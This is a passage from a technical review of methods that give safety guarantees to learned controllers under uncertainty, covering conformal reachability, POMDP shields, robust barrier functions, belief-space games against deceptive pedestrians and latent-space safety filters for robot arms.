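Conformal prediction can also account for errors in a learned model of how the system moves. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (Ma, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026) trains a policy together with a network that predicts the next state. The method compares the network's predictions with 1,000 new trajectories of the real system (simulated in the experiments) to calculate how wide a tube around a predicted path must be to contain the whole true path 90% of the time. It then predicts the path from each of 2,000 further starting states and checks whether the tube touches any unsafe state.

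If the tube stays clear in a fraction v of N starts, their lower bound on the probability of a safe run is

(v − √(ln(2/δ) / 2N)) · (1 − α) · (1 − δ)

The square root accounts for testing only N starts. The fraction of paths that may leave the tube, α, is 10%, and the chance that the tested starts were unrepresentative, δ, is set to 0.05.

The theorem assumes that the tube contains the true path 90% of the time from every starting state, but conformal prediction normally ensures this only on average over starting states. Using the average guarantee would mean subtracting 0.1 from the fraction of tubes that stay clear instead of multiplying that fraction by 0.9, which makes little difference when the fraction is close to 1.

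Ma and colleagues tested the method in seven simulated settings, including balancing a pole on a cart, following a lane and flying a drone. In the cart task, their policy kept a high guaranteed probability of safety for at least 50 steps, while none of the five alternatives had a useful guarantee beyond 20 steps. Two of the alternatives matched its guarantees for the drone, but they did so by hovering almost in place and earned very little reward.

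These guarantees are much weaker than those reachability analysis gives when the dynamics are known. Even if all 2,000 tubes avoid the unsafe states, the formula gives a safety probability of only 83% over a limited number of steps. Testing ten times as many starts would raise it to 85%. Raising it much further would require a smaller α. The tubes would then contain more of the true paths, but they would be wider and more likely to touch an unsafe state.

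## Can safety be guaranteed when the state is only estimated?

At 10 m/s, the filter takes control of the braking car 16.7 m from the obstacle. If the speed reading may be off by 0.5 m/s and the distance reading by 1 m, a car measured at 10 m/s may be travelling at 10.5 m/s and need 10.5²/6 = 18.4 m to stop on the worst road. The obstacle may also be 1 m closer than measured, so the filter has to start braking at a measured distance of 19.4 m.

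This correction is easy because full braking is the safest action in every state that fits the readings, so the filter only has to allow for the worst combination. Such a margin doesn't help when the obstacle may be in either the left or the right lane. The controller can stay safe if it knows which lane the obstacle is in, but it may not be able to if it doesn't know. A guarantee for a controller that has only an estimate therefore has to cover sets of possible states. When a model has finitely many states, a computer can work with those sets directly.

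### Tracking every possible state

The shield that Carr and colleagues built for POMDPs keeps a list B of all the states the system might be in. After action a and observation o, the new list is

B′ = { s′ : T(s, a, s′) > 0 for some s in B, and O(s′, a, o) > 0 }

This is a belief update that tracks which states are possible but not their probabilities. A list is "winning" if some policy, with only this list as its initial information about the state, reaches the goal with probability one and has no chance of entering a forbidden state on the way. The shield permits an action only if every list that could result from it is also winning.

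Take a grid with two rows of four cells, A1 to A4 on top and B1 to B4 below. B3 is a pit, B4 is the exit, and the other cells look identical. Each move takes the robot one cell in the chosen direction, or two if its wheels slip, and walls stop it. The robot starts in A1 and drives east:

| Moves east | Possible cells | Is south allowed? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A1 | yes |
| 1 | A2, A3 | no |
| 2 | A3, A4 | no |
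| 3 | A4 | yes |

After one move, the robot could be in A2 or A3. Going south would be harmless from A2 but would drop the robot into the pit from A3, so the shield blocks that move. After three moves, the robot must be in A4, whether or not it slipped, so it can go south to the exit.

This calculation does not use the probability of a slip. A3 is on the list after the first move whether the wheels slip once in ten moves or once in a million. Junges, Jansen and Seshia (2020), in *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs*, use the general result that two beliefs that give nonzero probability to the same states are either both winning or both not winning. The shield requires a failure probability of exactly zero, so even a very unlikely failure rules an action out.

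Leaving out a possible transition is far more serious than getting its probability wrong. If the designer forgot that the wheels can slip, the list would contain only A2 after one move, and the shield would allow the robot to go south. If the robot had slipped to A3, going south would take it into the pit. Its observations would not reveal the slip, because the two cells look the same.

Extra transitions do less harm. A transition that never happens can only add states to the list, which makes the shield more cautious, so the guarantee against entering forbidden states still holds. (The paper's introduction to this theorem states the condition backwards, but the formal definition requires the model to include every real transition.) The guarantee of reaching the goal requires a model with exactly the real transitions, because the shield might otherwise rely on a nonexistent one to get the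 robot to the exit.

### Why certainty is easier to compute than probability

A designer might prefer to accept a small risk, such as a 0.1% chance of failing to reach the goal safely, but this problem is harder. *A Symbolic SAT-based Algorithm for Almost-sure Reachability with Small Strategies in POMDPs* (2015) notes that finding the highest probability with which any policy can reach its target is undecidable in general, even approximately, which means that no algorithm can do it for every POMDP.

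Whether safety can be guaranteed with certainty is decidable, because a finite model has only finitely many lists of possible states. But the problem is EXPTIME-complete, so in the worst case the computing time grows exponentially with the size of the model. The memory a winning policy needs can grow exponentially too. In one of Junges and colleagues' test problems, a robot crosses a six-by-six grid with traps and learns only whether it is on a trap or at the exit. The model has 37 states and about a billion possible lists, and the eight-by-eight version has 65 states and about 3 × 10¹⁷.

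Junges and colleagues use a solver for logical formulas to look for simple policies instead of going through the lists one by one. A simple policy always takes the same action when it receives the same observation. They store every list from which such a policy wins. Later policies can then steer toward a stored list and switch to the policy that wins from there.

A small maze shows why the switch is needed. Three corridors lead down from a top passage. The middle one ends at the goal and the outer two end in traps. A robot halfway down an outer corridor has to go up, but one in the middle corridor has to go down, and all three corridors look alike from inside, so no policy without memory can do both. The solver first finds a policy that wins from the two ends of the top passage by driving to the middle and then down. In the next round, it finds that a robot in either outer corridor can go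 up and switch to that policy.

Junges and colleagues computed shields for the two trap grids in 2 and 30 seconds. A standard tool that represents all the lists at once took 6 seconds on the smaller grid and ran out of memory on the larger one. The faster method is sound, meaning every list it stores is winning, but it can miss winning lists that need more complicated policies, which makes the shield conservative. Once the lists are stored, running the shield takes little computation. *Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding* (2023) uses the same kind of store with a planner and checks each action only when the planner evaluates it.

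### Learning behind a shield

Carr and colleagues trained agents with and without shields on six grid problems with 37 to 5,976 states. Each shield took less than three minutes to compute. The shielded agents committed no safety violations during or after training. Without a shield, an average of 3,153 of the 5,000 training episodes ended in a violation, and the agents still committed 1,023 violations after training.

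The zeros were certain in advance, because the simulator and the shield used the same set of transitions. They confirm that the software works, but they are not evidence that such a model would be right for a real machine. The results on what else might have kept the agents safe are more informative.

Giving an agent the list of possible states, but no shield, did not keep it safe. In the trap grid, one such agent rated moving south at 784 points and moving west at 733. South was better from some of the cells on its list and risked a trap from others. The agent went south twice and hit a trap, with a penalty of 1,000. It had information about the danger, but it was maximising expected reward, as in the tiger problem.

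Shields also made learning faster in most of the problems. An agent acting at random in the trap grid crashed after about 12 steps, so it rarely found the exit. With a shield it could not crash, and it reached the exit after about 47 steps on average. But the shield does not steer the agent toward the goal. It guarantees arrival only if the agent keeps trying every permitted action, and it does not limit how long that takes. In a problem where the agent had to evade a faster robot, random behaviour inside the shield reached the goal in only 8% of episodes.

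Some agents learned enough from the shield to need it very little. When the researchers switched it off abruptly after 1,000 episodes, violations rose to 1,867 during training and 502 afterwards. When they gradually applied it less often, there were 27 violations during training and 5 afterwards. Gradual removal is a large improvement over training with no shield, but the proof no longer applies once the shield can be off.

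### Splitting a shield into parts

*Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) reduces the computation by dividing a large model into smaller parts, such as the four quarters of a grid. Each part includes the cells just across its border, where its calculation stops. The method computes a shield for each part separately, and the agent may take an action only if every shield permits it.

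A theorem guarantees that, with divided shields, no permitted sequence of actions enters a forbidden state. Every possible next state belongs to at least one part, and the shield for that part blocks the action if the state is forbidden. However, there may be no action that every shield permits. A robot on a grid can then wait, but one in the middle of a jump cannot. The theorem also covers only avoiding forbidden states, not reaching goals. During training, agents with divided shields reached their goals in 75% of runs, compared with 90% for agents with a single shield, although both did so in 95% of runs after training.

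Dividing the model saved a lot of time on large problems, cutting the computing time for a 16-by-16 trap grid from 6,314 to 1,504 seconds. The paper claims that the method handles environments two orders of magnitude larger than before, but its table of model sizes shows a smaller gain. The largest problems it solved had 1.6 to 5 times as many states as the largest that a single shield could handle, apart from one grid for which the table gives no total. The researchers also chose the divisions by hand to suit each problem.

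Even the largest of these models describes only a grid with a few moving objects. A robot's position and speed vary continuously, so its possible states cannot be listed. The usual approach is instead to estimate the state and bound the error of that estimate.

### Barrier functions with room for error

With an ordinary barrier function h, the filter must find a control that keeps h from falling too fast in the current state. When the state estimate is inexact, the control has to do this for every state within the error bound, and checking them all while the machine is running is usually impractical. In *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020) check the condition only at the estimated state and require a larger margin there.

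Write the rate of change of h as F(x) + G(x)·u, where F is the rate with no control and G is the effect of the control u. If the estimate x̂ is within ε of the true state, the filter requires

F(x̂) + G(x̂)·u − ε(a + b|u|) ≥ −α(h(x̂))

The constant a limits how much F and α(h) can change per unit of error in the state, and b does the same for G. The subtracted term is therefore at least as large as any mistake the error can cause. It grows with the size of the control, because a large control can do more damage than a small one when the state estimate is slightly wrong.

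For the braking car on the worst road, F = −v and G = v. If α(h) is h per second and only the distance is uncertain, by up to 1 m, the condition becomes u ≥ 1 − (h − 1)/v. This is the earlier filter with 1 m subtracted from the measured distance. If speed is also uncertain, the constants must cover the fastest change anywhere in the safe set, so the filter is usually more cautious than the exact calculation requires.

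A function that works with exact readings can fail this stricter test. Dean and colleagues show that, with unlimited control, the condition can always be met if the error stays below a limit at every reading:

ε < max{ |G(x̂)|/b, (F(x̂) + α(h(x̂)))/a }

The first term is large where the control affects h so strongly that the error cannot mask or reverse that effect. The second is large where the system would stay safe without any control. If the error exceeds both terms at some reading, h is not a measurement-robust barrier function.

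Sometimes no other choice of h would help. Suppose a balancing robot must not lean more than 10° forward or backward, and its tilt sensor can be wrong by up to 10°. When the sensor reads zero, the robot could be at either limit. It would need a push forward at one limit and backward at the other, so no response based on that reading alone is safe.

Limits on the control can make the safety condition impossible to satisfy. When the car's measured h falls below 1 m, even full braking fails the condition above, although it is still the best action. Engineers often add a slack variable, which lets the filter violate the condition, with a penalty, when no control satisfies it. The filter then always returns a control, but Dean and colleagues point out that it may no longer enforce safety. *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) addresses limited control and estimation error together,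 and notes that safe control with an uncertain state has received much less attention than safe control with a perfectly known one.

Dean and colleagues tested their robust filter on a simulated Segway, a two-wheeled machine that balances upright. With a constant tilt error of 0.2, the robust filter kept the Segway in the safe set, while an ordinary filter let it leave. They got the same result when they estimated position and tilt from camera images, using a model trained on 800 examples. The error in the camera test peaked at 0.201, just above the 0.2 they had set the filter to handle. The Segway stayed safe, but an error bound taken from data can be too low if the data are unrepresentative.

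The theory also assumes that each measurement determines the state uniquely. A camera image, for example, must contain all the information the controller needs, so that the only error comes from the learned model's estimate of the state. An obstacle hidden behind a corner violates this assumption, as does a floor that looks firm but isn't.

### Where the error bound comes from

Jahanshahi and Chen (2026), in *Control Barrier-Value Functions under Partial Observability*, use conformal prediction to bound the error of any state estimator. They record a set of runs in which the true state is known, take the largest estimation error in each run, and use these errors to set a threshold that the largest error in a new run should exceed with probability at most α. They use the largest error per run because each run contains many readings, so a threshold that covers 99% of individual readings could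 still be exceeded at least once in most runs.

The method then enlarges the obstacles by the error bound and computes a safety value for the estimated state instead of the true one. New measurements make the estimate jump or drift in ways the machine does not, so the calculation treats those corrections as a disturbance. This guarantees that the true state stays safe for a fixed period with probability at least 1 − α.

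The guarantee requires known equations of motion and valid limits on how fast the error can grow between readings. The recorded runs must also be of the same kind as the run that uses the filter, with the same controller. But the bound determines the filter, the filter changes how the machine moves, and the new movements may produce different errors. A designer who adjusts the filter therefore has to collect new runs.

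### Checking a controller that already exists

Lin and colleagues avoid the search for a safe control by starting with a controller that someone has already designed. Their method, RoVer-CoRe, combines the controller π, the estimator and the machine into one system:

ẋ = f(x, π(x + e), d)

Here e is the perception error, which can take any value within a stated bound. The controller responds to x + e, while the machine moves according to its true state x. With the controller fixed, only the error and the disturbance remain to be chosen, and the calculation gives both choices to the opponent:

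H(x, ∇V) = min over d and e of ∇V · f(x, π(x + e), d)

Standard reachability software can solve the resulting equation. If a starting state has a positive value, no sequence of errors within the bound can make this controller fail from that state during the period studied.

For a simple controller, the computer can find the worst error exactly. For a neural network, a verification tool bounds the commands the network could give for all estimates within the error bound, and the calculation then lets the opponent choose any command in that range. The result is conservative because some of those commands may never occur, but every state found to be safe is safe under the model.

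The first case study is an aircraft taxiing at 5 m/s. A neural network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading from images taken by a wing-mounted camera, and a simple formula turns these estimates into a steering command. The aircraft fails if it strays 10 m from the centreline within 20 seconds. Lin and colleagues measured the network's errors on test images from a flight simulator and repeated the safety calculation with increasingly wide error bounds. An aircraft starting on the centreline was provably safe with bounds covering up to 99.68% of the observed errors.

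This percentage describes errors in individual images, not the probability of a safe run. If the camera supplied ten images a second with independent errors, a 20-second run would have about a 47% chance of containing at least one error outside the bound. One such error would probably not send the aircraft off the runway, but the proof would not cover that run. However, the proof does cover the case where the error takes its worst value within the bound at every moment, which is unlikely in practice.

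The calculation also helped improve the controller. When the bounds covered 99.7% of errors, the original controller was no longer safe, but other settings of the same steering formula were. Some unsafe settings made the controller react too strongly to its estimated position, so it overcorrected when that estimate was wrong. Others made it rely too heavily on its estimated heading, so it drifted off the runway while its estimates showed it aligned.

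The second case study is a lunar rover that drives at night and tracks its position by camera. In the dark, its possible position error grows by 0.1 m per second in each direction. Turning on the headlights resets the error to zero but uses a lot of energy. Lin and colleagues analysed a planning controller and a neural network trained to imitate it. The network had a larger set of unsafe starting states than the planner, partly because it imitated the planner imperfectly and partly because the bounds on its commands were loose.

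Random testing of the planning controller missed many states from which the reachability calculation had found a sequence of perception errors that led to a collision. The tests simulated 10,000 runs with random perception errors from each point on the grid of states. A tenth of the runs gave almost the same answer, so more random tests would not have helped much. Random pushes had the same weakness in the tests of walking robots.

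Lin and colleagues used the same calculation to find how long the rover could safely drive in the dark from each state, and switched on the headlights only when that time ran out. This schedule kept the rover safe when it started from points where it would otherwise have crashed. It relies on the assumption that the lights remove all uncertainty at once.

A final comparison tested RoVer-CoRe against NNV 2.0, a verification tool that follows sets of states forward one step at a time. Both analysed the same neural network steering a rover past one obstacle, with position errors of up to 0.5 m in each direction. NNV's set of possibly unsafe states was 1.86 times as large as RoVer-CoRe's over half a second and 3.17 times as large over 2.5 seconds, because NNV's approximations accumulate. RoVer-CoRe took about 27 seconds on a graphics processor, and NNV took about 15 minutes on 24 processor cores.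 However, the rover has only three state variables, and RoVer-CoRe has the usual limits of grid-based methods.

### Why designing the best controller is a different game

RoVer-CoRe can tell a designer that a controller is unsafe, but that does not mean every controller would be. Trying different settings can find the best member of one family, as in the taxiing example. To find the best controller of any kind, it might seem enough to restore the choice of control to the equation and leave perception error on the opponent's side:

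max over u, min over d and e of ∇V · f(x, u, d)

But e no longer appears in the expression being minimised. A perception error does harm only by misleading the controller, which can't happen in this equation because the best u is chosen separately for each true state x. The safe set therefore stays the same however large the error is.

A correct equation has to require the controller to choose the same control whenever its observations have been the same. The value must then depend on everything the controller knows, such as a list of possible states or a belief, instead of a single state, and it must account for how that knowledge changes. The shields for finite models do this, but they need an exponential number of lists. For continuous states, the possible sets and beliefs form a space with infinitely many dimensions. Lin and colleagues leave this game to future work.

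*Estimation-Aware Reachability* solves a simplified version. It summarises the information about the state as an estimate and a covariance, a table describing how uncertain each estimated variable is and how the errors are related. The opponent chooses how far each new measurement differs from the estimator's prediction, within a bound that depends on the current uncertainty. The forbidden region is larger when the estimate is worse. In simulations, this method removed nearly all the collisions that occurred when a filter treated the estimate as the true state, and it was less conservative than adding an equally safe margin.

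The paper proves that the state is safe at any given moment with a chosen probability, but it does not prove that the state stays safe with that probability throughout a run.

Summarizing the possible states with an estimate and a covariance also makes the problem much bigger, because it adds variables. The braking car's two variables become five: two estimates and three covariance numbers. A walking robot with 36 variables, all estimated, would have 702. A covariance also describes only a single cloud of possible states around one estimate, so if the obstacle is in either the left lane or the right, the estimate may lie between the lanes, where there is no obstacle.

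## Can a controller count on what it will learn later?

At 10 m/s, a filter without information about whether the road is dry or slippery has to brake the car fully 16.7 m from the obstacle, although on a dry road it could wait until 10 m. A light test of the brakes would show which kind of road it is. If the car brakes at a fifth of full force for 0.3 seconds, it loses 0.30 m/s on a dry road and 0.18 m/s on a slippery one, and it travels about 3 m. A test that begins at 19.7 m or more leaves enough room to stop on either road, and if the road is dry, the car can delay full braking until 10 m. A test that begins at 18 m ends at 15 m, which is too late to stop on a slippery road.

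Full braking at 16.7 m would also reveal the road surface, but only after the filter had overridden the driver. Control engineers call this passive learning, because the information comes from actions taken for other reasons. In dual control, the controller chooses actions partly for what they will reveal.

In this example, learning avoids an unnecessary intervention but does not change which states are safe, because full braking is the right response on both roads. When the right response depends on the missing fact, future information can make a state safe. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s on the slippery road toward an obstacle that blocks one of two lanes. It needs 66.7 m to stop, but only about 28 m to move 3 m sideways if it can steer as hard as it can brake. Its sensor can identify the blocked lane from 40 m away. At 50 m, the car can no longer stop and does not know where to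 steer, but half a second later it will know, and will have about 12 m more than it needs to change lanes. The state is therefore safe, although an analysis that assumes the car will never find out classifies it as unsafe.

### Testing without relying on the answer

A test like the one with the brakes needs its own safety check, because the car must stay safe whatever the result. *A Formal gatekeeper Framework for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration* (Naveed, Agrawal and Panagou, 2025) describes such a check for a simulated quadrotor with unknown air drag. The planner first computes a backup path that is safe for every drag value still considered possible. It then proposes manoeuvres that would reveal more about the drag and surrounds each with a tube that contains the quadrotor's true path for all of those values. The quadrotor carries out a manoeuvre only if the tube stays clear of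 obstacles, the manoeuvre rejoins the backup path, and the total cost stays within a budget.

Afterwards, the method discards only the drag values that could not have produced the measurements under any allowed disturbance, so it never rules out a value just for being unlikely. In the first test, a six-second manoeuvre narrowed the range of possible drag values by 88%, and the total cost of the flight was 82.5% of the cautious plan's. In a narrow corridor with two unknown drag coefficients, many proposed manoeuvres failed the safety check. One range shrank by 88.8%, but the other shrank by only 34%.

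The proof requires exact knowledge of the quadrotor's state, a correct initial range for the drag, and a drag coefficient that stays constant. The brake test also relies on constant conditions, but a road can be dry during the test and icy 10 m later. *Trajectory Planning for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration* (Naveed, Singh and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to racing with unknown tyre friction. In that setting the planner has no backup that is safe by construction, so it checks plans against sampled friction values and disturbances, and the guarantee is therefore probabilistic.

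A machine's location can also affect how accurately it can measure its position. *Estimation-Aware Reachability* simulates a car that measures its position from a beacon, with larger errors at greater distances. The car starts near the beacon and drives away from it, past an obstacle. The filter that accounts for the growing uncertainty had no collisions in 2,000 runs and intervened in 29% of time steps. A filter that always assumed the greatest possible uncertainty also had no collisions, but it intervened in 49% of time steps.

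### Adding the belief to the state

A car approaching a person at the roadside can observe that some of the person's possible intentions are less probable, but it can rarely rule one out, because people do unlikely things. Belief-space reachability therefore adds the car's belief b to the physical state x, giving a combined state z = (x, b). The rule that updates the belief becomes part of the dynamics, so a step by the person changes both the person's position and the car's belief. With a finite list of hypotheses, the belief is a few probabilities, which avoids the infinitely many dimensions of the general problem.

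*A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion* (Bansal, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2019) uses this combined state to predict where a person might walk. The calculation drops actions whose probability is below a threshold and treats the rest as equally possible. It can also show how long learning will take. In one example, a robot starts out 90% sure that a person is moving at random, but the person is walking roughly straight ahead. The robot needs 3.2 seconds to become 90% sure of the truth if the person walks exactly straight, and 11.2 seconds if the person keeps walking 15° off that line, the largest deviation the calculation allowed.

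A planner can use the worst-case learning time to decide when to commit to one prediction of what a person will do. In *Analyzing Human Models that Adapt Online*, Bajcsy, Siththaranjan and colleagues (2021) simulated a car turning left at a junction while an oncoming driver might go straight or turn. The car's planner guarded against both possibilities at first, then committed to a plan for one of them. When it started by treating both as equally likely and committed after 0.33 seconds, a time chosen by rule of thumb, the cars overlapped by an average of 0.76 m at their closest. When it waited for the worst-case learning time instead, the average gap was 0.55 m. The car also got closer to its destination than one that guarded against both possibilities throughout. In another test, the same calculation showed that a person could hide a destination longest by walking in a zigzag.

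In both studies, the learning calculation covered only the person's movements, so the robot could not plan to act in a way that would reveal more. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Deception Game*, added the robot's own actions and made the calculation a game. Leaving out sensor noise and other disturbances, and keeping only the requirement to avoid failure, their equation is:

V(z) = min{ g(x), max over u, min over a in A(z) of V(F(z, u, a)) }

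Here u is the car's action, a is the person's action, and F gives the next physical state and the next belief. The hypotheses are types of person, such as a pedestrian or a Segway rider, and each type θ has a known set of possible actions. A(z) contains every action possible for at least one type with b(θ) ≥ ε, where the designer chooses the threshold ε.

The analysis excludes a type's actions from A(z) while its probability is below ε, but they return if the probability recovers. The calculation accounts for this because F includes the belief update. Setting ε to zero protects against every type at all times. Because the car knows its own belief, solving the equation gives the best action for each z without relying on information the car doesn't have. If the car can stay safe only by finding out what type of person it faces, the best action will be one that forces the person to reveal it.

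### An opponent that hides its type

In the main test, a simulated car drives past a person who is crossing the road. The person is either a pedestrian, who can move up or down the scene at up to 2 m/s, or a Segway rider, who can move only down, at up to 8 m/s. The car's controller is not given the person's type or which of nine places they are heading for. The combined state has 18 variables: seven physical variables, two type probabilities and nine destination probabilities. Because this is far too many for a grid, Hu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train the car's policy together with an adversarial person.

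The adversary learned to exploit the car's uncertainty. The equation does not require the person to behave consistently as one type, so the adversary could use any action in A(z). In one run, it alternated between pedestrian and Segway movements as the car approached, which kept both types plausible. The car then turned left, and the adversary moved up to block it. A Segway rider could not have made that move, so it exposed the adversary as a pedestrian. Since a pedestrian cannot move down quickly, the car turned right and passed in front of the adversary.

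Hu (2026), in *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference*, reports that the belief-space filter kept the car safe in 94.3% of 1,000 runs against such an adversary, compared with 77.7% for a filter that used only the physical state. The reported completion rates, 99.8% and 37.6% respectively, seem to count every run that ended within ten seconds, including crashes. In the 2023 results, which appear to come from the same test, the car finished safely in 94.1% of runs with the belief-space filter and 15.4% with the other.

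The difference in completion is better evidence for the method than the difference in safety. A filter that guards against every type should be at least as safe as the belief-space filter, if its values are exact and it starts in its own safe set. In a simpler version with five variables, which Hu and colleagues could solve on a grid, neither filter failed in 1,000 runs. The belief-space filter finished in 4.73 seconds on average, and the more cautious one took 6.27. In the larger test, the cautious filter's crashes probably came from errors in its networks or from starting states where it could not guarantee safety.

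### When the person does something unexpected

The proof depends on what Hu and colleagues call the Inference Hypothesis, which says that at every moment the car's belief gives a probability of at least ε to at least one type that could take the person's next action. This means the person never does something that only an already discounted type could do. If the hypothesis holds and the values are exact, a car that starts in any state with a positive value stays safe, however deceptive the person is.

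The threshold ε does not limit the probability of failure. With ε set to 0.2 for the two types, the car can ignore the movements of a Segway rider while still giving that type a probability of 19%. It relies on that probability rising above 20% before the person makes a movement that only a Segway rider could make. This can fail if inference is too slow, or if the designer set the threshold or the possible actions badly.

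The 2023 tests show what happens when the hypothesis fails. In the table, "belief" is the filter that uses the combined state, and "physical" is the filter that uses only the physical state and guards against every type.

| Person's behaviour | Failures, belief | Failures, physical | Finished safely, belief | Finished safely, physical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, obeys the hypothesis | 5.7% | 22.3% | 94.1% | 15.4% |
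| Adversarial, may break the hypothesis | 36.4% | 8.1% | 63.6% | 15.6% |
| Adversarial, trained without beliefs | 1.0% | 7.4% | 98.5% | 18.8% |
| Walks to a destination, with some randomness | 0.5% | 5.2% | 99.3% | 45.5% |

Once the adversary could break the hypothesis, the belief-space filter failed more than four times as often as the cautious one. It still finished safely more often, because the cautious filter usually ran out of time. Imperfect training does not fully explain the belief-space filter's higher failure rate. In the five-variable version, it failed in 3.3% of runs when the person could use actions from types with a probability as low as 5%, while the cautious filter still never failed. The belief-space filter looks much better for people who are not trying to cause a crash, but its proof does not cover a person who acts without warning.

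An adversary can mislead more sophisticated inference too. Hu and colleagues also tested a car that used a large neural network to predict another driver's path, which brought the combined state to 200 variables. Small changes in the other car's driving could greatly shift the predictions, and the trained adversary exploited this. The belief-space policy avoided collisions in the cases they show, but these all take place at a single junction.

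### Certifying only where inference is reliable

Hu's 2026 work measures how often the filter fails without assuming the hypothesis holds. The first certificate uses the binomial test that Lin and Bansal apply to learned safe sets. Of 20,000 simulated ten-second runs from the learned safe set, 438 failed. This result certifies a safety rate of at least 97.34% with 99.999% confidence.

Most of these failures involved bad inference. The person took an action outside A(z) in 475 runs, and 338 of those failed. Of the other 19,525 runs, 100 failed, or about 0.5%. Requiring a higher safety value from every starting state raises the certified rate but excludes many states where inference works well.

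Hu instead trained a classifier on a million simulated starting states to predict whether the Inference Hypothesis would hold for the whole run. The trusted inference region consists of the states in the learned safe set where the classifier predicts that the hypothesis will hold. On test data, the classifier rejected 4.67% of starting states and misclassified 0.92%. In 20,000 runs from the trusted region, failures fell to 107, which raised the certified safety rate to 99.21%. Inference had failed in 101 of those 107 runs, so a better classifier could remove most of the remaining failures.

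The certified rate rose because the car no longer relies on the filter in about 1 in 20 starting situations, not because the filter became safer. In those situations, the car has to hand control to a human driver or switch to a more cautious filter, if it has one certified for that state.

Both certificates hold only for the opponent in the simulations. Every run used the same trained adversary, and the classifier was trained to predict when inference would fail against it. A different adversary might deceive the car in situations where the classifier predicts that inference will succeed. The opponent's behavior made a large difference in the 2023 tests, where failures rose from 5.7% to 36.4% when the adversary was allowed to break the hypothesis. Hu expects less aggressive people to cause no more failures than the adversary did, which is plausible but not part of the guarantee. The certificate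 also assumes that the car's interventions do not change the distribution of encounters, but a person in the road may well react when a car suddenly swerves.

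## Can safety be learned directly from camera images?

The belief-space filter for cars relies on a designer's list of physical variables and types of person. For some tasks, nobody can write such a list. If a robot arm has to pick up an open bag of sweets without spilling any, the state would have to include the position of every sweet and the shape of the soft bag, and the equations of motion would have to describe how the sweets slide against the bag and one another. It is also unclear how the failure function g should measure the margin to spilling, although anyone can tell from a photograph whether sweets have spilled.

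A safety filter has to identify in advance the states from which a spill is unavoidable, because once the spill has begun it is too late to act. If the arm has just jerked the closed end of the bag upward, the sweets will fall out whatever it does next, even though the camera still shows a full bag. Reachability analysis identifies such states for a braking car.

### How a latent safety filter works

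Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, apply reachability analysis inside a world model, a learned model that predicts what will follow from each action. An encoder network turns each observation o (camera images and the arm's own position readings) into a latent state z, a compressed description made of numbers. A second network predicts the next latent state from the current one and the action a:

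zₜ = E(ẑₜ, oₜ)
ẑₜ₊₁ = f(zₜ, aₜ)

Here ẑₜ is the latent state the model predicted for time t before the observation arrived. The prediction network learns from recorded runs by comparing its predictions with the sensor readings that followed, so nobody has to supply equations of motion.

A third network, the failure classifier ℓ(z), takes the place of the failure function g. People label recorded images as safe or failed, and training pushes ℓ above zero for the safe ones and below zero for the failed ones. The classifier only detects failures that are already visible. To find the doomed states, Nakamura and colleagues use the discounted equation of Fisac and colleagues, with ℓ as the margin and the world model's predictions as the dynamics:

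V(z) = (1 − γ) ℓ(z) + γ min{ ℓ(z), max over a of E[V(ẑ′)] }

Reinforcement learning solves this equation approximately, using only futures that the world model predicts, so the real robot does not have to spill more sweets during training. Each predicted run starts from a recorded image and is short (25 steps in one test), because long predictions become unlike anything in the data.

At run time, the filter predicts the latent state that the proposed action would lead to and switches to the fallback policy unless that state's value is above a small threshold.

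The equation averages over the world model's predictions, whereas standard reachability analysis assumes the worst disturbance. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) notes that existing methods rely mostly on nominal predictions from the world model, and adds disturbances to the latent state.

### From a simulated car to a bag of sweets

The first test used a simulated car with three state variables, for which a grid method can compute the true safe set. The filter received an image of the scene and the car's heading. It wrongly rated 0.3% of all states as safe and 2.1% as unsafe. Its fallback policy was run from 250 starting states where a collision was avoidable, and it avoided a collision from 240 of them. A fallback policy trained on the car's true state avoided a collision from 246, so using images reduced performance only slightly in this test.

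Nakamura and colleagues then removed all right turns from the training data, and the filter rated a state unsafe if only a right turn could prevent a collision. This error made the filter too cautious, but a hazard missing from the data would make it too permissive. A filter cannot guard against an outcome its world model never predicts, so the recorded runs have to include some failures.

In the second test, a simulated arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It was allowed to touch, push and tilt the red blocks but not topple them. A task policy trained with a penalty for toppling still knocked a block over in 36% of 50 runs. The filter reduced this to 20%, and the arm lifted the green block in all the other runs. With a competing filter that estimates the risk of failure, blocks fell in 28% of runs at one setting. A stricter setting lowered that to 22% but left the task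 unfinished in 70% of runs. In one recorded failure, the safety value turned negative at step 14, as the blocks began to tip, and the classifier detected the fallen blocks at step 28.

For the test with sweets, the researchers recorded 1,300 runs on a real robot arm: 1,000 with random movements, 150 careful pick-ups and 150 that ended in a spill. To get a policy that would often spill, they trained one on demonstrations in which a person lifted the bag by its closed end while the opening was sealed. With an open bag and without the filter, this policy spilled in 11 of 15 runs, often losing most of the contents. With the filter, it spilled in 4 of 15, and three of those spills lost only a single sweet. A well-trained policy did equally well with and without the filter.

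The filter also prevented spills when the bag was a different colour or a black cloth covered the table. It failed with two kinds of M&M's, which come in stiffer bags. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the encoder handled the new appearance but the prediction network had only learned how one kind of bag moves. A robot would need some other way to detect that a bag is unfamiliar.

The method has no formal guarantee, since the world model, the classifier and the safety value can each be wrong. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) points out that errors in the world model also carry over into the safety value, so the filter may intervene too late when the predictions are too optimistic. Methods such as CARe, which prove limits on the error of a learned value, don't solve this problem, because they check the value against known equations of motion.

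Performance also varies greatly between tasks. In *Pixels to Proofs*, Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) used a latent reachability filter as a baseline in three simulated tasks. The filter was safe in every run when an arm had to keep a joint within limits, in 37% of runs when two arms moved a rope around an obstacle, and in none when a gripper had to carry a cube without lifting it too high. Their own method was safe in 100%, 100% and 94% of runs on the same tasks, in that order. This method plans a path through the latent space and surrounds the path with a tube, using conformal prediction to allow for errors in the world model and the classifier.

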